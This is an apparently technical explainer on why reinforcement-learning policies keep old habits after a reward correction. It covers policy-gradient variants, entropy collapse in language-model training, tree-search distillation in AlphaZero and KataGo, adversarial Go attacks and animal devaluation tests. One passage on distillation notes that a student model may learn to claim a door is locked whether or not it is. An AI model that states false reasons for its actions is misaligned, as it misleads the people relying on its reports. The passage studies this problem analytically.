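The temperature η sets how sharply the gate responds. A rare action with a high advantage gets a gate near 1, one with a very low advantage gets a gate near 0, and an action the policy almost always takes gets about one half. With η = 1, the robot's original straight trip would have a gate of about 0.91 and its key trip a gate of about 0.5.

The gate changes the average direction of the update, unlike the baselines in the previous section. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) calls the rule "deliberately biased" and notes that the baseline and the scale of the advantages matter more than in ordinary policy gradient. Refreshing the critic's baseline can therefore change the average speed of correction again.

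*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) analyzes what the gate does to a policy stuck on a worse action. As the temperature approaches zero, the gate removes every action with a negative advantage from the update, including the sealed window in the three-route example. The preference gap between fetching the key and going straight then narrows by about 0.0006β instead of widening by 0.0319β, which is the right direction but a very small step.

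For this zero-temperature rule they proved a bound on the escape time, measured as β times the number of updates:

time ≤ (4K / (Δε)) × ln(π(habit)/π(best))

Here K is the number of actions, Δ is the difference in reward between the best action and the habit, and ε is the combined starting probability of all actions except the habit. The bound applies to policies that start close enough to the habit and give the best action a probability of at least ε/K. It covers the time until the best action overtakes the habit or the policy leaves this region, whichever comes first.

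The bound is logarithmic in the ratio of the two probabilities, which Mei and Osband contrast with the potentially exponential delay of the ordinary gradient. But the bound also contains 1/ε, and with only two actions, ε is the probability of the better one. The original robot therefore gains nothing from the gate. At zero temperature it would need about 1,150 updates instead of 1,082, because it had no action worse than its habitual one to slow the change.

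Their experiments show the gated rule's advantage when a policy starts out strongly favoring a wrong action. They started a policy with 94% probability on the second-best of three actions and reduced the best action's lead, Δ, from 0.5 to 0.01. The time to escape grew faster than 1/Δ with the ordinary gradient and nearly in proportion to 1/Δ with the gated rule. They also trained a neural network to give the same wrong digit for every image of a handwritten number, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then let it relearn from rewards for 10,000 steps. After relearning with the ordinary gradient, the network made more errors the longer the wrong training had lasted, while with the gated rule its error rate was about the same regardless.

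The proofs assume the agent can adjust each state's preferences separately, which a neural network does not do. Mei and Osband give a counterexample with two equally likely states and a single parameter that sets the probability *p* of one action in both. The action earns 10 in the first state and loses 100 in the second, while the alternative earns nothing in either. The ordinary gradient correctly drives *p* to zero. The zero-temperature gate discards the action's large negative advantage in the second state and keeps its positive one in the first, so learning stops at *p* = 1/11, where the agent loses about 4.1 per attempt on average. At η = 1, learning stops near *p* = 0.116. The result on handwritten digits suggests such conflicts need not dominate in practice, but an agent whose habit helps in some situations and does serious harm in others resembles the counterexample.

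### What an entropy bonus buys

A more common remedy rewards the policy for keeping its options open. Policy entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, and an entropy bonus adds τ times the entropy to the reward. The effect on the update is as if each action earned an extra −τ ln π(a), which is larger for rarer actions. With two actions, the log-odds of the better one now rise per update by

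2βp(1 − p) [ g + τ ln((1 − p)/p) ]

For the robot with τ = 0.1, the bonus adds 0.46 to a gap of 0.5, nearly doubling the first update toward the better action. This addition shrinks as the habit weakens and becomes negative once the better action is more likely than the worse one. The policy therefore converges to a softmax of the values divided by τ, in which the worse action always keeps some probability.

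| Strength of bonus (τ) | Updates to reach 50% | Share of key trips at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,082 | 0% |
| 0.1 | about 650 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | about 470 | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | about 265 | 27% |

A weak bonus is worth using here because it cuts the lag by 40% and leaves the robot fetching the key on fewer than 1% of its trips. A bonus strong enough to cut the lag by 75% leaves it fetching the key on more than 25% of its trips, even though the critic has the right values.

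If the bonus was in place during the original training, it also limits how strong the habit can get. With τ = 0.2 and the old gap of 1.0, the probability of going straight would have settled at about 0.7%, however long training lasted. This limit matters most after a long period under the old rewards, because without the bonus the habit would have kept getting stronger. But the bonus applies to all rare actions, good or bad, so in the three-route example it would also encourage trips to the sealed window.

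Mei and colleagues proved that exact updates with a fixed bonus approach their biased target exponentially fast, whereas without a bonus the shortfall after t updates shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. To remove the bias, they suggest either switching the bonus off once the best action is the most likely one or reducing it gradually. Their upper bound on the number of updates needed before the switch grows with e^(1/τ), where τ is the strength of the bonus, so a very weak bonus may need to stay on for a long time. They have only partial results for gradual reduction.

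### Why the convergence proof does not settle the matter

One could object that policy gradient provably reaches the best policy, so a leftover habit will cure itself. The proof is real. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues showed that after *t* exact updates at a learning rate of 0.4, the agent's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

5 / (c²t)

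where *c* is the lowest probability that the best action has had so far. They also proved that *c* never sinks to zero, so the shortfall eventually disappears.

The constant *c* accounts for the delay, as it did in the similar bound for natural policy gradient. For the robot with two routes, the theorem guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after 500,000 updates, though the robot would reach that level in about 290 at that learning rate. In the three-action example, *c* falls during training, and the delay of more than 7,000 iterations is consistent with the theorem. Li and colleagues' exponential example is also consistent with it, because the theorem for tasks with many states contains a similar constant and gives no lower bound for it.

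The theorem also assumes conditions that an agent in use may not meet. Rewards stay fixed, and training continues for as long as necessary. For tasks with many states, the theorem also assumes that training can start in any of them. Mei and colleagues constructed a case where training never starts in one state and the policy settles permanently on a worse action there.

Of these conditions, an engineer is most likely to break the one that requires unlimited training. If the engineer corrects the robot's critic and then runs 500 more updates at β = 0.1, the proof still holds, but the robot fetches the key on 98 trips in 100 when training ends.

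## When the better action is never tried

The update counts so far assume that each update covers every action, whether or not the agent took it. Most agents learn only from the actions they take, so an action that the policy never samples adds nothing to training, no matter how high the critic's estimate for it is.

With an accurate critic, nearly all of the robot's correction comes from its rare straight trips, so nearly all of the lag is spent waiting for them. At β = 0.1, it needs about 56 straight trips on average to reach even odds, and it makes about 1,082 trips in all to get those 56. If it started with a one-in-a-million chance of going straight, it would need about 148 straight trips and 10 million trips in all.

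### How often a rare action turns up

If an action has probability *p*, a batch of *n* independent choices contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model with a realistic batch size of 1,024 responses per step, 16 for each of 64 problems. If the better action has a probability of 0.001, a batch of 1,024 choices contains it at least once 64% of the time. At a probability of one in a million, about one batch in a thousand contains it.

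A better response can easily have a probability as low as one in a million in a language model, which builds each response from many tokens (words or parts of words). It has that probability if it departs from the habitual response at three tokens and each departure has a probability of 1%. The figures above also overstate the chance of trying the better action, because they assume that all 1,024 choices arise in the same situation. In that batch, each problem gets only 16 responses, and 16 tries have just a 1.6% chance of including an action of probability 0.001.

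In the previous section's rough PPO counts, the probability of the better action rose by 20% in every round. Suppose instead that it rises by 20% only in rounds whose batch contains the action, and otherwise stays the same.

| Better action starts at | Batches of 1,024 that contain it | Rounds to 50%, if every batch did | Rounds to 50%, with the waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 22 | 22 |
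| 0.1% | 64% | 35 | 37 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 47 | about 96 |
| 0.001% | 1% | 60 | about 630 |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 72 | about 5,900 |

Sampling barely matters when the better action has a probability of 0.1%, but it accounts for almost the whole lag at one in a million. A batch ten times as large would only make up for a tenfold drop in probability. Sampling slows the plain softmax gradient less, but only because its exact updates are already so slow.

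The assumption that the action's probability stays the same between sightings may be too optimistic. An update that reinforces one action lowers the preferences for the others, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows that this also holds for tokens that a language model did not sample. An untried action can therefore become rarer before the agent tries it. Some samplers also discard the least likely tokens altogether, so an action among them is never tried.

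### Groups with nothing to compare

Many language-model developers train models without a critic. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. If every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. A robot trained on groups of eight trips would fetch the key on all eight in 92% of groups.

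Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that with pass-or-fail rewards and groups of eight, such groups become the majority once the success rate drops below 8.3%. They then trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter coding model to imitate worked solutions, for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, and gave each version 400 steps of GRPO. Before GRPO, the version with the most imitation training had the highest success rate, 18.7%, compared with 15.1% for the version with the least. After GRPO, the order reversed. At its best, the heavily trained version solved 48% of problems within ten tries, and the lightly trained one solved 81%.

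In one run of the heavily trained version, the success rate fell to 2.0% by step 200. At that rate, about 85% of groups contain only failures. Aphale and Liu call the result "gradient death" and suggest that leftover momentum from earlier updates and weight decay keep degrading the policy. The run had partly recovered by step 400. But the success rate had already fallen to 8.5% by step 50, before it crossed the threshold, so the all-failure groups explain the slow recovery better than the original fall. A larger model that started with success rates of 35% to 41% never came near the threshold and did not collapse.

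### A wait with no upper limit

A rare action will eventually be sampled if its probability holds steady, but under natural policy gradient without a baseline, it may never be. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, attribute this to how quickly the update rule shifts probability toward whichever actions are sampled.

Suppose the robot uses that rule with β = 0.1. Each key trip earns 0.5, which widens the preference gap by about 0.05, so the odds of going straight shrink by about 5% per trip. If the robot keeps fetching the key, the chances of going straight on each future trip add up to about 0.2. About 81% of such robots would never go straight again.

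The plain softmax gradient is safer here, even without a baseline. With it, each key trip widens the gap by only 0.1 times the probability of going straight, so the habit strengthens more and more slowly. That probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of trips. The sum of 1/*t* has no upper limit, so the robot is certain to go straight eventually, and only about one robot in a thousand would make 1,000 trips without doing so.

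Mei and colleagues prove that no rule in a broad class can both be guaranteed to reach the best action and have some chance of converging faster than 1/*t*. This reverses the ranking from the exact case, where natural policy gradient was faster and just as reliable. The proofs assume positive, noise-free rewards. Using an accurate critic as the baseline removes the danger for this robot, but a critic that still underestimates both routes would bring it back.

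### Entropy collapse

How rare do alternatives become in practice? Researchers usually track policy entropy, which for a single choice is

H = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the robot's 99% habit has 0.056, and a 99.9% habit has 0.008. For a language model, researchers average the entropy over the tokens in its responses.

Researchers who train language models on problems that a program can check often see this average fall close to zero early in training, which they call entropy collapse. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entropy of a mathematics model fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, with a sharp drop in the first 50 steps. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes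 a collapse outside mathematics, in a search agent at step 30.

Jin and colleagues trained the same mathematics model under many settings. To give a sense of scale, the last column below shows a choice between two options that has the same entropy as each final value. In practice, entropy is uneven across tokens, with most nearly certain and a few very uncertain.

| Training setup | Final entropy (nats) | Less likely option in an equivalent two-way choice |
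|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 2.5% |
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 | 0.3% |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 0.3% |
| Several updates, upper clipping limit raised from 20% to 28% | 0.539 | 23% |
| One update per batch, only 616 similar problems | 0.024 | 0.4% |

The clipping limit has the largest effect in the table. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the upper limit tends to block updates that would have raised entropy. But clipping cannot be the only cause of the collapse, because their model's entropy also collapsed with one update per fresh batch. In that setting nothing is clipped, since the policy has not yet moved away from the one that produced the data.

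That result also complicates the case against reusing old samples. He and colleagues found that two or four updates per batch sped up the collapse, while a single update led to a gradual decline in entropy and better final test scores. Xu and colleagues saw almost no difference between one update and eight, but they gave the single-update version nearly three times the learning rate, which may explain why the two curves matched. Fresh samples seem to slow the collapse without reliably preventing it. When He and colleagues increased the batch from 64 to 256 problems and kept four updates per batch, entropy fell at least as fast.

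The evidence on narrow data is less clear than it appears in the table. A set of 616 randomly selected problems ended at 0.029, close to the 0.024 for 616 similar ones, so the small number of problems seems to matter more than their similarity.

Jin and colleagues identify positive advantages as the main cause of the fall in entropy. A model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, and rewarding those tokens makes them likelier still and the others less likely. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, compared with 0.884 when they used only tokens with zero or negative advantages. The cause is still under debate. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists explanations based on clipping, model architecture and training dynamics, and adds its own, which is that variance accumulates over long training.

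A policy should become more certain as it finds better actions, so low entropy alone is not a fault. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, counts a fall in entropy as collapse only if reward has also stopped rising, and then returns to an earlier version of the model. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the model with four updates per batch averaged slightly higher on mathematics than the model with one (45.0% against 44.1%), but it solved a smaller share of the problems at least once in 64 attempts (71.3% against 74.4%).

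A collapsed policy can therefore perform well on the reward it was trained on and still have trouble learning a different one. He and colleagues describe such a model as "resistant to updates from training data". These experiments measure how rare the alternatives become, but not how long a correction would take, because none of them changed the reward partway through.

### Stuck on a local peak

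Some policies don't need to sample the better action at all. In continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers such as motor torques, a common design is a deterministic policy, which outputs one action μ(s) for each state. An action-value critic can rate any action, tried or not. Training moves the policy's output in the direction in which the critic's value rises:

change in μ(s) ∝ slope of Q(s, a) with respect to a, measured at a = μ(s)

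The update uses only the critic's slope at the current action. Suppose the robot chooses a heading, with the key cupboard 40 degrees to the left, the door 40 degrees to the right and a blank wall between them. A perfect critic assigns 0.5 to the cupboard heading, 1.0 to the door heading and 0 to the headings in between. At the cupboard heading, the slope is zero and a small turn either way lowers the value, so the policy can stay there through any number of updates even though the door's value is twice as high.

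In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) altered a pole-balancing task so that only actions in certain separate regions had any effect, then trained an agent with TD3, which uses a deterministic policy. At the end of training, the policy's action was at a peak in its own critic's value estimates, but not the highest one.

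They also tested a single policy with a near-optimal critic. Their remedy trains several policies and takes whichever proposed action the critic rates highest. They trained such an agent with three policies until it performed optimally, then removed two of the policies and kept the critic. Performance dropped significantly because the remaining policy could not find the actions that the critic rated best. This is close to the case of a corrected critic with an uncorrected policy, although they had not changed the reward.

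In *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025) compared TD3 with an agent that has no policy and picks the action its critic rates highest. They ran each method ten times on restricted tasks of the same kind.

| Restricted task | TD3, average score | Direct choice by value, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 783 | 1,000 |
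| Running (HalfCheetah) | 2,277 | 4,358 |
| Hopping | 1,407 | 1,974 |

The hopping scores varied so much between runs that the difference in them is weak evidence. The two methods also train different critics, so the policy may not account for the whole gap. TD3 did better on five of seven ordinary versions of such tasks, which suggests that the trouble comes from values with several separate peaks.

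More exploration does not necessarily move the policy. Random variation may lead the agent to try the distant action, and the critic may then learn its value, but the policy stays where it is unless the critic's slope at the policy's current action changes. Jain and colleagues also tried periodically resetting TD3's networks in a grid-world task, but no version beat ordinary TD3.

### Situations that training no longer visits

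A policy can also keep a habit because training never includes the situation where the habit occurs. Suppose the building has an east and a west entrance, and the robot chooses the key 99% of the time at both. After the change, it trains only at the east entrance. If the policy stores separate preferences for each entrance, the west habit will never change, even if an engineer installs a critic with correct values for both.

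A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so an update at the east entrance spills over to the west. For a small update, the two changes in the preference gap are related by

change at west ≈ κ × change at east

where κ measures how far the two gaps depend on the same parameters in the same way. It can be positive, zero or negative, and it usually changes during training, but holding it fixed shows the range of outcomes. If κ is 0.5, then by the time the robot reaches even odds at the east entrance, it still fetches the key 91% of the time at the west. If κ is −0.5, the west habit has grown to 99.9%.

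Helpful spillover also shrinks once the robot mostly goes straight at the east entrance, because its updates there become small and only a fraction of each carries over to the west. With κ = 0.5, the west entrance reaches even odds after about 2,160 exact updates, twice the lag at the east. With κ = 0.25, it takes almost 10 million.

Jin and colleagues found that spillover in language models can be large and mixed. They trained only on mathematics, yet with four updates per batch the average score on a coding test rose from 3.6% to 12.4%. On an instruction-following test, the average also rose, from 22.7% to 29.8%, but the share of prompts that the model got right at least once in 64 attempts fell from 80% to 70%. The model had lost some of its rarer successes, which a later correction would have to build on.

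A successful correction can stop training from changing an old habit. Once the robot goes straight to the door, it no longer visits the key cupboard, so training doesn't update what it does there. If someone later leaves the robot beside the cupboard, it may still pick up the key and carry it to the door, even though the door has no lock.

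## Policies distilled from a planner or a teacher

The agents discussed so far learn from rewards they collect themselves. A distilled policy, or student, learns from examples of what a teacher chose, so a correction to the teacher's values reaches the student only through new examples. In some systems the student also guides the teacher's search, so the student's old habits can distort the examples that should correct them.

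### Distilling once

To make a distilled version of the robot, an engineer runs a planner on many trips, records the routes it picks and trains the student to pick the same ones. Let q(a) be the share of the teacher's choices that went to action *a* in a given state. Training with the standard cross-entropy loss changes a softmax student's preferences by

Δh(a) = β(q(a) − π(a))

This update contains no reward, value or advantage, so a student deployed without its planner keeps its key habit after the manager removes the lock, until someone distills it again.

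That takes few updates. If the planner now always goes straight to the door, the rule matches the cross-entropy update described earlier. With β = 0.1, a student that starts with a 1% chance of going straight to the door, as before, passes 50% after about 28 updates, compared with 1,082 for policy gradient. It needs 40 if it starts at 0.1% and 74 if it starts at one in a million. The planner's examples show the student the better route, so it doesn't have to find it by chance first.

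These counts assume that the engineer discards the old examples. If the engineer instead adds new examples to 10,000 old ones, 99% of which show the key route, the student learns the mixture. The engineer would need 9,800 new examples to make the two routes equally common in the data, and running more updates would not change that number.

### A student that guides its own teacher

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, runs distillation in a loop. Its successor MuZero does the same but plans with a learned model of the game. In both, the student is a neural network that gives a probability for each move and a value for the position. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search made up of hundreds of simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play to a new position, and the program averages the network's value for that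 position into its estimates for the moves that led there. The program then trains the network's move probabilities to match the share of simulations that each move received.

At each position, the search takes the action with the highest score:

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value returned by simulations that took the action, and P is the student's probability, or prior, for that action. N is the number of simulations through the position, and n is the number that took this action. The constant c sets the weight of the prior. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a search with a very large c approximately reproduces the student's probabilities, while one with c near zero follows the estimated values.

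Older Go programs had other ways to estimate moves they had barely tried. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, explains that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, dropped them because its policy network gave better priors. This made the search stronger on average, but also more dependent on the student's priors for moves the student rates as unlikely.

### How long the search ignores the open door

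Suppose the robot plans this way with c = 1.5. An engineer has corrected the value of the key route to 0.5, and any simulation that goes straight to the door correctly returns 1.0. The student still assigns a low probability *p* to going straight.

A route that the search has never tried has no Q, so the designer has to choose a starting value. If all N simulations so far have gone to the key, the search first tries the door when

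start + 1.5p√N > 0.5 + 1.5(1 − p)√N / (1 + N)

One choice is to start at 0, the worst possible outcome in this example. Another is to start at the parent's value, the average at the current position, which is 0.5 here. The condition then reduces to N > 1/p − 2.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, uses a rule between these two. It sets c to 1.1 and starts an untried move at up to 0.2 below the parent's value, depending on the total prior probability of the moves already tried (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). The table applies all three rules to the robot's rewards.

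| Prior for going straight | Simulations before the first try, starting at 0 | Starting at KataGo's reduced value | Starting at the parent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 16 | 9 |
| 1% | about 1,300 | about 510 | 99 |
| 0.1% | about 113,000 | about 35,000 | 999 |

According to Wu, AlphaZero trained with 800 simulations per move. KataGo's main run recorded training examples from searches of 600 simulations at first and 1,000 later. If the open door has a prior of 1%, a search of any of these sizes would miss it when untried routes start at 0 and find it easily when they start at the parent's value. If the prior is 0.1%, a search that starts untried routes at the parent's value would first try the door on the last of KataGo's 1,000 simulations. A search that starts them at 0 would need more than the 65,536 simulations per move that researchers have given KataGo in some of the test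 games described below.

Correcting the value of the key route does not always make the planner try another route sooner. If the untried route has a prior of 1% and a starting value of 0, the correction cuts the wait from about 4,640 simulations to 1,300, because the key route no longer looks so much better. If the untried route starts at the parent's value instead, the correction doesn't change the wait, because that starting value falls along with the key route's value.

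Correcting the value of the door route doesn't shorten the wait. KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, described a similar limit to a user who wanted the program to analyze moves it tends to overlook. The user had tried a setting that adds a bonus to chosen moves, but the developer said the bonus works only if the search already examines the move on its own.

### How the loop preserves the habit

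Once the search tries the door, the correction is fast. With a prior of 1% and an initial value equal to the parent's, the first 99 simulations go to the key and the other 701 to the door, so the student's new target is 88% for going straight. If the program runs a fresh search for every update at β = 0.1, the student passes 50% after about 30 updates.

With a start at 0, all 800 simulations go to the key, so the target is 100% for the key and each update makes going straight a little less likely. After 1,000 updates, the probability of going straight falls to about 0.33%, and the search would need more than 10,000 simulations to try it. The search uses correct values throughout, yet training still strengthens the habit.

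A sharp threshold separates these outcomes. With 800 simulations and a start at 0, the student must assign a probability of at least 1.3% to going straight. At 2%, the door already gets 54% of the simulations. Exact policy gradient has no such threshold in the two-route example.

The prior's effect on the search is related to the penalty that some language-model training places on a policy for departing from a reference policy. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the shares of simulations given to each action approximate the policy that maximizes estimated value minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The penalty shrinks as the search grows, and *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives its weight as C/√N, where C is the exploration constant and N is the number of simulations.

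For the robot, though, this penalty is small. With C = 1.5 and 800 simulations, its weight is about 0.053. If the search had accurate values for both routes, the best policy under the penalty would go straight about 90% of the time, whether the prior was 1% or 0.1%. The habit persists because the search has no value estimate for a route it hasn't tried.

Small searches are also poor at overriding the network's mistakes. Wu notes that unless a search uses fairly many playouts, it usually stays close to the prior and the policy doesn't readily improve. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) tested this on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, looking for positions where adding two irrelevant moves would make KataGo choose a much worse move than it should. The researchers found such positions in every game when KataGo used 25 simulations or fewer, and in 68% of games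 when it used 50.

Old search results can also delay the correction. KataGo draws its training examples from a window of recent games, which had grown to about 22 million positions by the end of Wu's main run. At the run's average rate, generating that many positions would take more than a day and a half, so the student would keep learning from old searches for about that long after a correction.

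The value estimates may also be wrong. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) suspect that MuZero adapts poorly to local reward changes partly because it updates values only for situations it visits (*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*).

### Noise, forced visits and softer priors

Designers of these programs know that a search can overlook good moves, and they have several remedies. The most common is to add random noise to the priors at the root of the search, which is the position where the program has to move. KataGo, like AlphaZero, uses

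P = 0.75 × student's probability + 0.25 × random share

where the random shares add up to one over all legal moves. With only two routes, the door's random share averages one half, which raises its prior from 1% to about 13%. The search would then try it after about 17 simulations, even with a start at 0. Root noise would almost certainly cure the robot.

A Go board has 361 points, and the noise usually falls on only a few of them. Suppose a good move on an empty board has a prior of 0.1%, and the values are the same as the robot's. If untried moves start with a value of 0, the noise raises the move's prior enough for the search to try it within 800 simulations in only about one search in 60. If they start at the parent's value, this happens in roughly one search in ten. That may be enough for an opening position that comes up in thousands of games, but most later positions come up only once.

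Noise at the root also doesn't help the search explore decisions further down the tree, which get fewer simulations. If the choice between key and door is a few steps ahead and gets 40 of the 800 simulations, the door needs a prior of about 2.4% for the search to try it at all, even if its value estimate starts at the parent's value.

A single try may not be enough if the network misjudges the result. Wu observed that a good move found through noise could get a bad first evaluation, after which the search ignored it. KataGo therefore forces the search to give each such move a minimum number of visits:

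n(forced) = √(2PN)

This guarantees four visits to a move with a prior of 1% after noise in a search of 800 simulations. But the rule applies only to root moves that have already received at least one visit, so it doesn't help a move the search hasn't tried.

Forced visits also create a problem for training, because most moves that noise brings up are bad and the student would learn to play them. Before training, KataGo therefore subtracts the forced visits from every move that the search did not find to be good, and drops any move left with a single visit. This protects the student from noise, but it can also remove a good move that the search found too late. If the search first tries the open door on its last simulation, that move has only one visit and is dropped, so the student never learns it.

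Forced visits and this pruning seem to help ordinary learning. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) added them to an AlphaZero variant that starts its practice games from different positions, and the program learned more from the same amount of play. The test measured general progress, which only weakly indicates how fast a program drops a particular habit.

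Softening the priors raises the probability of every unlikely move and lowers that of the likely ones. KataGo does this at the root with a temperature of 1.03, which would raise the robot's 1% to only 1.14% and shorten the wait from about 1,300 simulations to 1,020. Raising 1% to 10% would require a temperature of about 2.1. Increasing c also shortens the wait. Doubling it to 3 would cut the wait to about 450 simulations, but the search would also spend more simulations on every other neglected move, most of which are rightly neglected.

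### Blind spots in Go programs

The best-documented failures of these remedies come from Go programs. In most of these cases, the program never learned the right move, whereas the robot learned a route that later stopped being the best. The Go cases therefore show how hard it can be to get a neglected action into the training loop, but not how long a once-useful habit lasts.

*Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes a case in which a low prior and a wrong value supported each other. The researchers trained an AlphaZero-style Go program and then a second program to exploit it. The exploiter steered games towards boards where the first program would end the game and lose if it passed. The first program gave passing a very low prior, so its search did not consider passing until the very end of the game. When it did, the network valued passing at 1.0, a certain win. With enough search the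 estimate fell, in one instance to 0.23, but by then passing had so many visits that the program passed anyway. The researchers' best guess was that the program had seen such boards in self-play only at the very start of games.

The clearest example of how much computation retraining can take is a single Go problem, the 120th in a Japanese collection from 1713, which many players consider the hardest ever composed. *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, reports that earlier programs missed many of the problem's key moves. The KataGo team trained their strongest network for another week on 28 graphics processors, starting about 70% of the practice games from positions in the problem. All of the network's previous training had taken 19 days on similar hardware.

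Most of those games began partway through variations that human players had already studied, though the team never labeled the good moves. Even so, KataGo rediscovered one of the strangest moves in the main line, known as the guzumi, only in the last few days. By the end it played the problem well, and its moves suggested improvements on the best human solution. A low prior could explain the delay, but the post doesn't give the priors for the guzumi, and the network may also have misjudged the positions that follow it.

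The developer intervened in the search more directly to address another weakness, the flying dagger, a very complicated corner opening in which a player must find certain unusual moves to avoid falling behind. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, a release note, describes training in which 5% to 10% of the data came from outside positions, though the games themselves were still self-play. Some of these positions carried a "hint", which guaranteed that the search would add noise to a possible good move and examine it more deeply. A hint in effect forces a first try of one named move, which the general remedies don't do, but someone has to know the move already.

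This work took place in the last 40 days of a 157-day run on about 46 processors. During that time, KataGo's developers were trying several kinds of outside data, with what they called mixed results. The main network's rating had risen by 74 points in the three weeks before the experiments. It then stayed between 1,680 and 1,698 for four weeks, until a lower learning rate raised it again. According to the release note, the new networks should understand the opening significantly better but might be slightly weaker in ordinary self-play.

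The weakness doesn't seem to be limited to one network. Researchers later trained a Go program with a different architecture and without the hand-made positions. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with their games, reports that this program appeared to have the same trouble with the flying dagger.

KataGo's best-known blind spot probably comes from an error in the value rather than a neglected move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that is weak at Go but won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. The program won by surrounding a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. Wu's hypothesis is that the network counts the open points next to such a group several times over and so rates the group as safe. If so, a better prior alone would not fix the problem.

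In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from such positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a KataGo network using 1,600 visits. After further training by the researchers, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a May 2024 network that had received over twice as much of this training. A new version of the attack still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The team found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, but the defenses did not carry over to new variants.

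Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be the cause, because a program that plays only opponents like itself faces little pressure to explore. The key-and-door loop has the same weakness, since the student's own priors guide the searches that train it.

Retraining on a blind spot can also damage other skills. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network trained for several months on small boards with three processors, using positions that included known blind spots. The network became much stronger on small boards, but its judgment on full-size boards got worse and it seemed to have forgotten some important openings. The developer also expected it to have different blind spots. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page says that training on particular blind spots continued through 2025, so the repairs are still incomplete.

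Sometimes the policy is right and the values are wrong. *Diversifying AI* (2023) examined AlphaZero on difficult chess puzzles. At the first step of one puzzle, the network favored the correct move and accurately valued it as a draw, but wrongly valued the other moves as wins. At a later step, it gave the correct move a low prior and predicted a win after every legal move. Self-play training that started from puzzles corrected both the prior and the values at that later step.

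### Copying another model's transcripts

Many developers train a language model on transcripts that another model wrote. This is usually distillation of the first kind, done once and with no further use of the teacher. At each point in a transcript, training raises the probability of the word the teacher wrote next. The student gets no record of what reward the teacher expected or what the teacher would have done under a different reward.

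Two teachers for the key-and-door task could fetch keys for different reasons, one because it values getting into the room and the other because it values having keys. As long as every door is locked, they can write exactly the same transcripts. A student would then end up with the same weights whichever teacher wrote its transcripts. Transcripts may carry traces of the teacher that a human reader would not notice, but even those can reach the student only through the text.

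Transcripts that include reasoning give the student more information than actions alone. If the teacher writes "the door is locked, so I need the key", the student learns to write that sentence before it fetches a key. It may have learned to fetch the key only when the door is locked, and will then go straight through an open door. Or it may have learned only that the sentence and the action go together, and will then write that the door is locked whether or not it is. Transcripts from locked doors alone are consistent with both possibilities, and which one the student learns depends partly on what it had learned before.

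When an engineer distills again after correcting the teacher, the new transcripts have to include situations where the corrected teacher acts differently. For example, if the first teacher comes to prefer going straight whenever a door is open, the new transcripts have to include open doors. Transcripts collected only at locked doors will match the old ones, and the student will not change.

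## Devaluation tests in animals and trained agents

Psychologists have been running experiments on leftover habits the longest. In a devaluation test, an experimenter makes an outcome less valuable and then checks, before any retraining on the action, whether the animal still works for it. AI researchers have run related tests on artificial agents. Most of these experiments show that old behavior can persist, but few isolate the correction lag, because behavior can also persist when the agent's value estimates are still wrong.

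### The lever and the spoiled food

*Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an early version of the test. Animals learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the animals developed an aversion to it. When the animals returned to the lever, pressing it no longer produced food. Those with moderate training pressed less than before, but those trained long after they had mastered the task kept pressing.

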